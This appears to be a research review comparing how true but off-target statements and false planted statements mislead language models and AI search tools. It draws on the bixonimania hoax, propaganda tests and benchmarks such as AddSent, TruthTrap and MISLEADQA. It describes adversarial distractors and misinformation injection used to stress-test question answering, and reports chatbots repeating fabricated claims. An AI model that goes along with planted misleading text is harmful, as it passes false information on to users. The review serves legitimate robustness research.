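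Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* also found that the tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones.

### An invented disease

Two cases that journalists reported in 2026 show what happens on the open web, where nobody controls the share of false documents. The first began in March 2024, when Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by too much blue light from screens. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* recounts that she described it in online posts and then uploaded two fake studies to a server for papers that have not been peer reviewed.

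The researcher left plenty of clues that the papers were fake. In them, she thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, named the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder, and stated that the papers were made up, according to Dnews' *Ερευνήτρια στη Σουηδία εξαπάτησε την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*.

Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini advised seeing an eye doctor, and the search engine Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000 people. A peer-reviewed article also cited one of the fake papers, and the journal retracted the article after *Nature* asked about it.

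Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, quoted in To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), says that language models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like a medical study than when it looks like a social media post. That may be true in general, but it can't explain the chatbots' first answers. According to Dnews, the blog posts appeared on 15 March, Copilot and Gemini were already describing the disease on 13 April, and the first fake paper appeared on 26 April. Four weeks is a short time for new text to reach a model through training, so these chatbots most likely found the posts through a search.

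### Foreign propaganda

In the second case, chatbots did much better. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

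NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it correctly somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. By that standard, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim about the monastery. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and associated accounts.

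Some failures were partial. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

The chatbots also challenged false claims more often than ordinary search results did. NPR counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. Microsoft Bing's failed on most, though Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context.

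### Why did the outcomes differ?

The most likely reason is the number of true documents available. Before Thunström's posts, nobody had any reason to write that bixonimania doesn't exist, so a search for the word could return only her inventions. The propaganda concerned real events that reporters had covered, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The experiments with planted documents are consistent with this. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, the system that performed best on Wikipedia questions lost 14 to 39% of its exact-match score on those questions, and 18 to 50% on questions about COVID-19 news, for which the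 collection held less good evidence.

This can't fully explain the bixonimania case. Some users got the diagnosis after describing only their symptoms, such as dark circles around the eyes, and a search for those symptoms would find many sound medical pages.

The chatbots in NPR's test probably did better because some of the stories were already seven months old. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that as corrections appear online, models begin to cite them, so its regular audits test claims in the month they are spreading.

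The chatbots were also two years newer. In 2024, ten chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 32% of their responses to NewsGuard, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). NewsGuard's questions, chatbots and scoring all differed from NPR's, so comparing the two results doesn't reliably measure progress. The reports on bixonimania list striking wrong answers but give no failure rate, and nobody seems to have counted how often a chatbot said it had never heard of the disease.

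Not all newer systems rejected bixonimania. In spring 2026, Perplexity still described it as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe idea, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*. *Nature* published its account of the hoax that April, so searches could now find a prominent correction. About a month later, ChatGPT told the Hindustan Times columnist that it didn't recognise bixonimania as a standard medical term and that it might be a typing error or a joke. ChatGPT did not mention the hoax, so it may have answered without finding the correction.

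## Why did research concentrate on false distractors?

The altered Wikipedia pages, the invented disease and the propaganda stories all misled through false statements, as did most of the distractors researchers wrote for their own tests. Shafiei and colleagues (2026), who built TruthTrap, write that work on adversarial question answering typically uses only false or fabricated statements. Wang and colleagues (2026), who built MISLEADQA, describe earlier work as mainly about false or irrelevant context.

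Neither team explains why research concentrated on false distractors. Researchers who studied misinformation had an obvious reason to use false statements. Most of the others didn't say why they chose them, so any explanation is an inference from how they built their tests.

### Jia and Liang asked only for compatibility

Jia and Liang required an added sentence to be compatible with the correct answer, but the sentence could be true or false.

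AddSent's distractors were false because the program filled them with stock answers, which could produce a true statement only by luck. One AddSent sentence gives the share of nitrogen in the atmosphere of Mars as 21.8%, when the real figure is about 3%. To write a true statement, the program would have had to answer the altered question, and it had no source of facts for that. Often the altered question had no answer, as when it asked about a quarterback in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a game that never existed.

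At least one distractor may well have been true. For the question "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the distractor read "Tanzania is curbing corruption" after the crowdworkers corrected it. That is true if the Tanzanian government has had any success against corruption. The model wrongly answered "corruption". One case proves little, but this attack worked without a stock answer or an obvious falsehood.

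Ordinary SQuAD paragraphs also contain true distractors. The paragraph about John Elway mentions that Peyton Manning played in a Super Bowl at 39, which is true but doesn't answer the question about Super Bowl XXXIII. The BiDAF ensemble didn't choose Manning, but it answered Jeff Dean after a false sentence about him was added. True sentences did sometimes mislead models. FastQA, for example, gave the date of Fresno's record high as that of its record low. The crowdworkers who wrote SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions also used such sentences. But a tester who relies on true distractors is limited to those already in the paragraph. A tester who adds sentences can do so for nearly every question, and can compare a model's answers to the same paragraph with and without the addition.

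### What did false statements make easier?

A program can make a false statement from almost any question or passage by replacing a few words. AddSent, AddDoc and the entity substitution in Longpre et al. all work this way. A true distractor requires a second fact that supports a plausible wrong answer, such as who was mayor in another year.

TruthTrap shows how much work this can take. Shafiei and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.7 draft 15 questions from each of 150 Persian Wikipedia pages about Iran, each with a misleading hint. Two annotators then cut the 2,250 drafts to 1,000. The first checked the facts against Wikipedia and rewrote weak hints, and the second reviewed the result. For a question about which province grows the most saffron, the draft hint argued that South Khorasan is large and populous and so must grow a lot of it. The annotator replaced this guess with a fact, that saffron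 originated in a county of South Khorasan. Shafiei and colleagues call the process time-consuming and hard to scale, and give this as the main reason why the dataset is small. (The cut from 2,250 to 1,000 probably exaggerates the failure rate, since they wanted exactly 100 questions in each of ten categories.)

True distractors did take work to produce, but false ones could too, as AddSent's reliance on crowdworkers shows. True distractors can be easy to produce if the facts are already in a table. Wang and colleagues built 400 of their 959 main questions from official records of minimum wages in 43 American states and the District of Columbia. A program only has to find two years in which a state's wage differed, or two states whose wages differed in the same year, and put the figures into a template. The records go back to 1990, so someone could have done the same in 2017. The drawback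 is that all 400 questions are about minimum wages.

A tester who looks for a true distractor may also pick a second correct answer by mistake, such as a joint mayor of Brackwell. Inventing both the mayor and the town avoids this problem.

Careful checking seems to keep the problem small. Wang and colleagues write true distractors that differ from the question in exactly one detail, such as the year, and require a single correct value in both cases. Two language models screened their 1,100 candidate questions for any kind of fault and flagged 266. A person reviewed these and dropped 64, about 6% of the total. In a later audit of 150 questions, both annotators accepted 149. In any case, wanting to keep the correct answer unique can't explain the use of passages like the one about a war on Taiwan, which deliberately contradict the correct answer.

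### Memory and the choice of false statements

Invented answers are useful for testing language models because they are easy to trace. A model that names Jeff Dean as a Super Bowl quarterback almost certainly got him from the added sentence. A true distractor is harder to trace, because the model may have learned the same fact in training and confused it with the right one. In TruthTrap, models picked the hint's wrong answer on about 22% of questions without any hint. Testers therefore have to measure this rate first, or keep only questions that the model answers correctly without context, as Wang and colleagues do.

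Tests of knowledge conflict used false statements to show whether a model answered from the passage or from memory. If the passage is true and the model's memory is correct, both lead to the same answer, such as "Germany". Replacing "Germany" with "Taiwan" in the passage makes the two answers differ. A tester can also create a conflict with true passages by choosing questions that the model gets wrong from memory, as Kortukov and colleagues did. But a model that follows the passage is then right, so such a test can't measure how easily a text misleads it.

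None of this applies to the models of 2017, which had almost no knowledge of the world, so the truth of a distractor can hardly have mattered to them. AddAny's strings of words, which are neither true nor false, lowered their scores even more than AddSent's sentences did. A true distractor with similar wording would probably have worked about as well, so Jia and Liang lost little by using false ones.

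The choice between true and false distractors matters more with large language models. A model that has learned there was no Champ Bowl can reject the Jeff Dean sentence as false without comparing it with the question. Its correct answer is then weak evidence of how well it matched the passage to the question. A true distractor prevents this, because the model can reject it only for being about something else.

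### Misinformation as the threat

Jia and Liang built their attacks to measure understanding, and mentioned only in passing that resistance to attacks can be a goal in itself, as in spam detection. Several later teams made resistance their main goal, which put true distractors outside their subject. Their titles reflect this goal. Pan and colleagues wrote about injecting misinformation, Weller and colleagues about defending against disinformation, and Hong and colleagues about "counterfactual noise".

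This is the best-documented reason, but it explains only work from about 2021 on. It also leaves out much of what can go wrong in a search. For example, someone who asks for this year's tax threshold and gets last year's from an accurate page has a wrong answer, though nobody has spread misinformation.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Other researchers tested models with text that was true, or at least not false, but called it irrelevant context, noise or distracting passages. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, cite Jia and Liang as predecessors and apply the idea to school arithmetic. They made 58,052 altered versions of 100 problems that language models could solve, using templates to add one irrelevant sentence to each version. They checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged.

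In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The correct answer is $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With this sentence included, the model answered $96, $960 and $192 under three prompting methods.

The story is invented, so whatever the problem states about its characters is true within it, including the sentence about the neighbour. That sentence resembles a true, out-of-scope statement because it is accurate but about the wrong person.

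Shi and colleagues mainly tested Codex, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. When they had it reason step by step, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was unrelated, such as a remark about someone's shoe size. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%, and taking the most common answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

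Shi and colleagues also report a much stricter score:

macro accuracy = problems solved in every altered version / all problems

By this measure, step-by-step reasoning scored 6%, and none of the four basic prompting methods scored more than 18%. These are worst-case figures, like AddSent's. The sample had about 40 versions of each problem, so a model that erred at random on 5% of versions would solve every version of only about 13% of the problems (0.95⁴⁰).

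### Reports from the wrong year

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used distractors closer to those in TruthTrap and MISLEADQA. For their test, RGB, they took questions from recent news so that models could not answer from memory. They then ran a web search and separated the documents that contained the answer from those that did not, which they call "noise". For a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, the noise includes reports about the 2021 prize.

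In one example, ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model, was asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, which was $18.76 billion. It answered $16.86 billion, which it took from a document about the same quarter. That figure was correct but covered only Tesla's car business.

Each question came with five documents. On the English questions, ChatGPT's accuracy was 96.3% without noise, 90.0% when three of the five documents were noise, and 76.0% when four were. When all five were noise, ChatGPT should have abstained, but it did so at most 45% of the time.

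Chen and colleagues also tested false documents, on a separate set of questions. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English ones correctly without documents, but only 9% with documents in which the researchers had changed the answer. The harm was far greater than in the noise test, which used off-target documents, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to falsehood, because at least one document in the noise test still gave the right answer and the altered documents did not.

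In RGB, the false documents took more work because the researchers edited them by hand, while a search engine supplied the off-target ones. Whether true distractors take more work than false ones depends on how much control a tester wants. A search returns plenty of off-target text, but not necessarily text that supports a particular wrong answer.

Some of the noise in RGB is false, such as rumours from before Apple announced its Vision Pro headset that it would be called Reality Pro. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), which still uses RGB, describes the noise as "irrelevant or inaccurate content" without separating the two.

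### Passages that match the question but lack the answer

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) used real Wikipedia text. Their example of a distracting passage gives the colour of Joséphine de Beauharnais's horse when the question is about Napoléon's. For each of 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, they searched 21 million passages and put the highest-ranked ones that lacked the answer next to the gold passage. For comparison, they did the same with passages picked at random.

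The table shows the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, in per cent, with the gold passage placed right before the question.

| Passages added | Distracting | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

A single distracting passage lowered accuracy by almost 14 points, but a single random one lowered it by nearly 8, so more than half of the larger drop may have come simply from adding text. With 18 passages, the random ones did almost no harm, while the distracting ones reduced Llama 2's correct answers by a third.

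The starting accuracy of 56.4% is suspiciously low for a model that has the answer in front of it. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and got nearly the same figures. They traced many errors to the instructions, which asked for answers of at most five tokens (words or parts of words), and to a limit that cut every answer off after 15. With a better prompt and a higher limit, Llama 2's accuracy on the gold passage alone rose from 60.9% to 81.3%. But they tested the improved set-up only with random passages, so they did not establish how much distracting passages reduce accuracy when the model can answer properly.

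Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a better idea of this. They gave a model one passage without the answer, told it to decline if the answer wasn't there, and measured how likely it was to answer anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

They then combined the gold passage with either a weak distractor, which scored below 0.2, or a strong one, which scored above 0.8. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, weak distractors lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points and strong ones by 5.9 to 11.5. Llama 3.3, the largest model, lost the least accuracy to strong distractors, but its 5.9-point loss was still substantial. Passages that distracted one model also tended to distract the others.

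Amiraz and colleagues took some of their passages from a search and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the rest in four styles. In one style, the passage covers a closely related topic. For example, if the question is when Abraham Lincoln was born, the passage gives the birth date of his son Robert, which is true but about the wrong person. On average, these passages were the least distracting of the four styles. Passages that tentatively gave a wrong answer, with words like "may have", were the most distracting.

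Despite that ranking, true statements about the wrong thing can probably be very distracting. The passages that an ordinary search found in Wikipedia were among the most distracting, and most of what Wikipedia states is presumably true. A search can pick the closest match from millions of passages, while Claude wrote only one per question in each style.

A passage can mislead a model even when it says the wrong answer is wrong. One of the questions asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage points to *Honeysuckle Rose*. Another passage states that many people believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but calls this a misconception. Given both passages, the small model Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

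More recent tests have kept to the same categories. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of distractor to eleven existing datasets: random documents, random chat histories, and text that a language model wrote to resemble the question. On the multi-hop questions of MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without a distractor, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with text written to resemble the question. They removed distractors that helped to solve the problem but describe no check of whether the rest were true, so it is unclear whether true or false statements caused the steep fall.

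### How far does the observation hold?

Most of these researchers chose distractors by what the text lacked or left unchanged, so they did not need to know whether the text was true. The table lists the criterion used in each test.

| Test | Source of the distractors | What a distractor had to satisfy | Truth checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | Program and crowdworkers | Doesn't contradict the answer | No |
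| Shi and colleagues | Templates | Doesn't change the answer | Not applicable |
| Chen and colleagues, noise test | Web search | Lacks the answer | No |
| Cuconasu and colleagues | Wikipedia search | Lacks the answer | No |
| Amiraz and colleagues | Wikipedia search and a language model | Neither contains nor implies the answer | No |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Wikipedia, edited by hand | True but misleading | Yes |
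| Wang and colleagues | Public records and earlier datasets | True for a different entity, time or place | Yes |

Shafiei and colleagues' observation therefore holds for distractors written to promote a particular wrong answer, which were nearly always false from AddSent to ClashEval. The observation is too strong for the field as a whole. HotpotQA's standard distractors have been real Wikipedia documents since 2018, and tests with retrieved passages were common by 2024. Those tests must have included many true statements that didn't answer the question. Nobody counted them, so the results can't be separated by whether the distractors were true.

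Wang and colleagues' description, "false or irrelevant", fits better, and they name RGB and the work of Amiraz and colleagues as exceptions. Their main, narrower claim to novelty is that no earlier study had compared a true, out-of-scope statement with a false one that supports the same wrong answer to the same question.

*Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced RAG-Bench, which seems to be the closest alternative. For each question, this test supplies a gold passage and three kinds of noise: a retrieved passage on the subject, a passage retrieved for some other question, and a second gold passage with the answer replaced by a wrong one. The first and third kinds come close to a true and a false distractor for the same question. But the retrieved passage may not support any definite wrong answer, let alone the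 one in the altered passage. If a model does worse with the altered passage, the reason could be that the passage is false, or simply that it offers a clear answer to copy. Havaldar and Santus, who also test irrelevant and false context separately, have the same difficulty comparing the two.

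## Do true but off-target statements mislead models as much as false ones?

In TruthTrap, a true but off-target statement often leads a model to a wrong answer when it is the model's only context. MISLEADQA compares true and false statements directly by pairing one of each that support the same wrong answer. The false statement misleads models far more often, even when the gold context is also present.

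### A true hint and no other evidence

Shafiei and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on the 1,000 questions of TruthTrap, in Farsi and in English translation. Each question comes with four possible answers, an explanation that states the correct one, and a hint that is true but about something else. The models answered each question without help, then with the explanation, then with the hint. The words "Here is a piece of information" introduced the explanation or hint, and the models had to return only the number of an answer.

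One question was about the home country of Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife, who was Swiss. The models answered Switzerland when given the explanation, which identifies her, but most answered Germany when given the hint about his marriage to a German student in 1931.

The models' answer, Germany, is wrong, but they did not misread the hint. It omits Jamalzadeh's earlier marriage, so a person unfamiliar with him might well guess Germany too. Other hints are easier to reject. One question is about when the University of Tehran's Institute of Journalism opened and which foreign university helped. The answer is 1337 in the Iranian calendar, with help from the University of Virginia. The hint is that Johns Hopkins University helped to set up a doctoral programme in cytopathology in 1343. A careful reader can see that this is a different programme, but would still have to know or guess the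 answer.

The table shows the average results in per cent.

| | English: correct | English: lure | Farsi: correct | Farsi: lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 48.3 | 22.7 | 48.4 | 22.1 |
| With explanation | 96.8 | 2.0 | 96.8 | 2.4 |
| With hint | 22.8 | 67.1 | 24.7 | 65.7 |

With the hint, the models did no better than random guessing, which would give 25%. GPT-4o appears to have been the least affected, but its figures are unreliable because the results list the same pair, 43.99% correct and 41.58% lures, for both Farsi questions without a hint and English questions with one. Leaving GPT-4o out makes the effect slightly larger. In English, the other eight models' accuracy fell from 47% to 20%, and the rate at which they chose the lure rose from 23% to 69%.

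The models often had to guess, since they could not abstain and got fewer than half of the questions right without help. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four at random, its accuracy is

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

where *k* is the share of answers it knows. An accuracy of 48% then means that the models knew about 31% of the answers and guessed another 17% correctly. If the hints had spoiled only the lucky guesses, accuracy would have stopped falling at 31%, but it fell to between 23% and 25%. So by this rough estimate, the hints also overrode at least a fifth of what the models knew.

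Shafiei and colleagues also asked the models whether each hint was true, false or uncertain. All the hints were true, but on average the models labeled only 45% of them true in English and 50% in Farsi. Models could still be misled by hints they did not label true. Mistral Small labeled 11% of the English hints true, yet it chose the lure on 69% of the questions when given the hint. On average, models changed their English answers after 50% of the hints they had labeled uncertain, but after only 38% of those they had labeled true, probably because a model that can confirm a hint has more information about the subject and so is more likely to have the right answer too.

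### The hint beside the correct explanation

Shafiei and colleagues also gave models both the explanation and the hint. This test is much more like AddSent, because the text now determines the answer. Accuracy averaged about 83% in both languages, roughly 14 points lower than with the explanation alone. These errors are harder to excuse than answering Germany when the hint is the only evidence.

Models differed widely in how well they ignored a true distractor when the prompt also contained the correct answer. In English, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 98.5% with the hint, almost the same as without it. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 98.5% to 81.8%, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fell from 92.9% to 57.3%.

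TruthTrap has no false hints, so it can't show whether a false statement would have done more harm.

### The same lure from a true and a false statement

Wang and colleagues, who built MISLEADQA, wrote a true and a false statement for each of their 959 questions. One question asks who was prime minister of India on February 10, 2012, and the gold context names Manmohan Singh. The true, out-of-scope statement says that Atal Bihari Vajpayee was prime minister in 2002. The false, in-scope statement says that Vajpayee was prime minister on February 10, 2012. Both support the same wrong answer. The false statement copies the gold context and changes only the answer. The true statement never shares more words with the question than the other two do, so any extra effect it has can't come from a closer match in wording.

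Each question has four named answers and a fifth option, "Insufficient information". Six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered every question without context, with each of the three statements alone, and with the gold context before or after each misleading statement. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first.

The main measure is the lure rate:

lure rate = questions on which the model now picks the lure / questions it answered correctly without context

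When the gold context is present, the measure also excludes the few questions that the model got wrong with the gold context alone, and averages results across the two orders. The table shows lure rates in per cent.

| Model | True, out-of-scope, alone | False, in-scope, alone | True, with gold context | False, with gold context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3 | 63.7 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.4 | 70.9 | 0.7 | 26.0 |
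| Qwen3-32B | 24.6 | 85.4 | 0.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1 | 77.8 | 0.1 | 18.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.4 | 77.9 | 0.6 | 20.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.8 | 76.7 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| Average | 29.3 | 75.4 | 0.9 | 21.0 |

On their own, the false statements misled the models in about three-quarters of cases and the true ones in just under a third. OLMo-2-13B is an outlier, since it followed true statements almost as often as false ones. Without it, the average for true statements falls to 20.6%.

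The 46-point gap between the two averages is too large to be due to chance. Many of the questions are closely related, especially the 400 about minimum wages, so Wang and colleagues repeated their calculation with those 400 counted as one group. Even then, the plausible range for the gap was 30 to 57 points.

Errors caused by true statements are harder to excuse, though. A model that answers "Vajpayee" after reading about 2002 is neither faithful to the context nor factually correct. It should abstain or answer from memory. On average, the models gave the correct answer in 56.8% of these cases and abstained in 12.2%.

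### Did the models really know the answers?

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by luck, and a lucky guess is easy to change. Wang and colleagues checked this on 200 questions by rearranging the answers. When they kept only the questions that a model got right under three different orders, the lure rate fell from 27.7% to 17.6% for true statements and from 71.1% to 57.9% for false ones. Without OLMo-2-13B, the rates on these questions were 9.5% for true statements and 56.3% for false ones. A true, out-of-scope statement therefore seldom changes an answer that a model knows well, but a false, in-scope one still does more than half the time.

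The results for different kinds of question support the same conclusion. The table shows the average percentage of questions that the models answered correctly without context, followed by the lure rates for each statement alone.

| Kind of question | Correct without context | True, out-of-scope | False, in-scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people or places with the same name | 30 | 73.6 | 94.7 |
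| Minimum wage, another state | 39 | 31.0 | 99.6 |
| Minimum wage, another year | 44 | 35.9 | 98.5 |
| General questions, another time | 49 | 28.0 | 82.5 |
| General questions, another place | 80 | 7.6 | 37.3 |

The models scored 30% on questions about shared names, such as the population of one of Ohio's Adams Townships. Guessing among the four named answers would give 25%, so that score must include many lucky guesses. The true statement misled the models nearly three times in four on these questions, but less than one time in twelve on general questions about places, which they could usually answer without it. The kinds of question also differ in subject and wording, so knowledge may not be the only reason. But the pattern suggests that a true, out-of-scope statement misleads a model mostly when the model lacks the answer.

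This may also explain part of the difference from TruthTrap, where hints raised the rate at which models chose the lure by more than 40 points. TruthTrap averages over all questions, whether or not the model knew the answer, and doesn't let models abstain.

### What changes when the gold context is there?

Adding the gold context almost eliminated the harm from true, out-of-scope statements but not from false ones. The models chose the correct answer 98.8% of the time when the gold context appeared with a true statement and 77.1% of the time when it appeared with a false one. The difference makes sense, since only the false statement contradicts the gold context.

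False statements misled the models far more often when they came before the gold context, which the average does not show. The models chose the lure in 38.1% of cases when the false statement came first and in 3.9% when the gold context came first. For Qwen3-14B, the rates were 51.5% and 0.4%. With true statements, order changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

Since the models had already given the right answer without context, their memory should favour the gold context in either order. Position favours whichever statement comes first, so it conflicts with memory only when the false statement comes first, and the models then often follow position. Both statements followed the question in the prompt, so the first was also closer to the question. Wang and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models favoured the first statement or the nearest one. Either way, this is another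 reason why a false page can do more harm when it ranks high in a search. The models abstained because of the contradiction in only 1.7% of cases.

The 0.9% for true statements is probably lower than a user would see in practice. Most of the contexts in MISLEADQA are a sentence or two that give the date, place or person outright, and Wang and colleagues point out that vaguer documents may mislead more. In TruthTrap, adding a true hint beside the correct explanation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 36 points in English, while in MISLEADQA the same model hardly ever chose the lure when the gold context was present. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since accuracy also falls when a model picks some other wrong answer, but most of the contrast must come from the material. Annotators edited TruthTrap's hints to be persuasive, and many of them, like the one about Jamalzadeh's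 marriage in 1931, don't make explicit how they differ from the question.

Real documents also seem to cause more trouble. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test in which the company Seekr asked two models 80 questions about the US Treasury's financial statements. With only the correct statement, Llama-3.3-70B got 95.0% right and Qwen2.5-72B got 92.5%. When Seekr added similar statements from other years, accuracy fell to 85.0% and 87.5%. The added statements were true but out of scope, and both models are larger than any in MISLEADQA. However, the test is small, so the drops amount to only eight and four questions, and chance could easily explain the drop of four.

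When the system had to search all the Treasury statements itself, accuracy on the questions it answered was 37.1% with Llama and 30.4% with Qwen. Sugue attributes most of that loss to the search picking the wrong year's statement. The model then had a true but out-of-scope document and no gold context. MISLEADQA's true statements also did most of their harm under those conditions.

### Do models notice that a statement is about something else?

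A model might follow a true, out-of-scope statement because it fails to detect that the date or place differs from the question's. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed the models 200 questions, each with one statement at a time, and asked whether the statement was about the same entity, time and place as the question. They told the models to ignore whether the statement was true.

The models correctly accepted every gold context and 96% of the false, in-scope statements, but they recognised only 62.4% of the true, out-of-scope statements as about something else. Gemma-3-12B recognised 194 of 200 and Qwen3-14B 179. Qwen3-32B, though larger, recognised only 91, and Llama-3.1-8B only 65. Even the weaker models could have classified these statements correctly by comparing the dates, places or names, which every statement gives explicitly.

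Overlooking the difference accounts for only some of the errors. On questions they had answered correctly without context, models chose the lure 66.1% of the time when they had judged the out-of-scope statement applicable, and 20.3% of the time when they had correctly rejected it. OLMo-2-13B raises the second figure considerably, having chosen the lure on 38 of the 61 questions where it had rejected the statement. The other five models averaged about 12%. Gemma-3-12B recognised nearly every mismatch but still chose the lure on 13 of the 99 questions where it had rejected the statement.

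The models judged the statements and answered the questions in separate requests. A model that identifies the wrong year when asked about it may not check the year when answering a question. The results therefore don't establish that models detected the mismatch and followed the statement anyway, but they do suggest that models able to make the comparison don't always make it unprompted. Similarly, TruthTrap found that models followed hints they had labeled uncertain or false in a separate test.

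### Why did the instruction mostly produce abstention?

If models can often recognise a mismatch when asked, telling them to look for one should help. Wang and colleagues tried instructing models to use only evidence about the exact entity, time and conditions in the question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory. The table shows the models' results with and without this instruction, in per cent.

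| Context | Instruction | Correct | Lure | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, out-of-scope | No | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| True, out-of-scope | Yes | 7.0 | 15.1 | 77.9 |
| False, in-scope | No | 17.9 | 75.4 | 6.4 |
| False, in-scope | Yes | 13.9 | 69.4 | 13.2 |
| Gold and true, out-of-scope | No | 98.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Gold and true, out-of-scope | Yes | 93.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Gold and false, in-scope | No | 77.1 | 21.0 | 1.7 |
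| Gold and false, in-scope | Yes | 42.3 | 12.6 | 44.5 |

When the context held only a true, out-of-scope statement, the instruction halved the lure rate. But correct answers fell by about 50 points, so the models lost three or four correct answers for each lure they avoided. Abstention was the only permitted response, because the context held no applicable evidence and the instruction ruled out memory. The instruction worked well by the standard of faithfulness, but a user who wanted to know who was prime minister in 2012 would be worse off, because the models could have answered correctly from memory.

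OLMo-2-13B still chose the lure in 62.6% of cases with the instruction, which again skews the average. For the other five models, the rate fell from 20.6% to about 5.5%, so they could evidently apply a rule about scope when given one.

The instruction did little to stop false, in-scope statements from misleading the models when given alone, because it told the models to follow applicable evidence without correcting it. When the gold context was also present, it contradicted the false statement, so the models should have abstained. Gemma-3-12B did so in 99.4% of these cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in only 7.2%.

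The instruction most clearly hurt accuracy when the models had the gold context and no contradiction. With the gold context alone, accuracy on all 959 questions fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, and with a true, out-of-scope statement beside it, accuracy fell by five points. In both cases the instruction called for the correct answer, so these losses were mistakes. A milder instruction might avoid some of them, for instance by asking the model to check the date and place but letting it answer from memory. Wang and colleagues changed all three requirements at once, so their results don't show which one lowered accuracy.

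### Was it the falsehood or the scope?

MISLEADQA's two statements differ in both truth and scope, so the test can't show whether the false one misled models more because it was false or because it was about the right date, place or person. Separating these explanations would require statements that are both false and out of scope, the kind that AddSent mostly used. For the question about 2012, such a statement might say that Vajpayee was prime minister in 2015, when Narendra Modi held the office.

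If *F* is the lure rate for the false, in-scope statements, *S* the rate for the true, out-of-scope ones, and *X* the unknown rate for false, out-of-scope ones, the gap splits into two parts:

*F* − *S* = (*F* − *X*) + (*X* − *S*)

The first part is the effect of scope, measured by comparing a false statement about the question with a false statement about something else. The second is the effect of truth, measured by comparing a true statement with a false one when neither is about the question. MISLEADQA shows that the two parts add up to about 46 points but doesn't give the size of either.

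Scope probably accounts for most of the gap. Being false gives a statement no obvious advantage over a true one with the same wording, and should make a model more likely to reject it if the model can recognize the error. The false statements in MISLEADQA contradicted answers that the models had just given correctly, yet they misled more often than the true ones, presumably because they offered an answer to the question. If so, false, out-of-scope statements would mislead about as often as true ones, and a gold context would remove most of their effect too.

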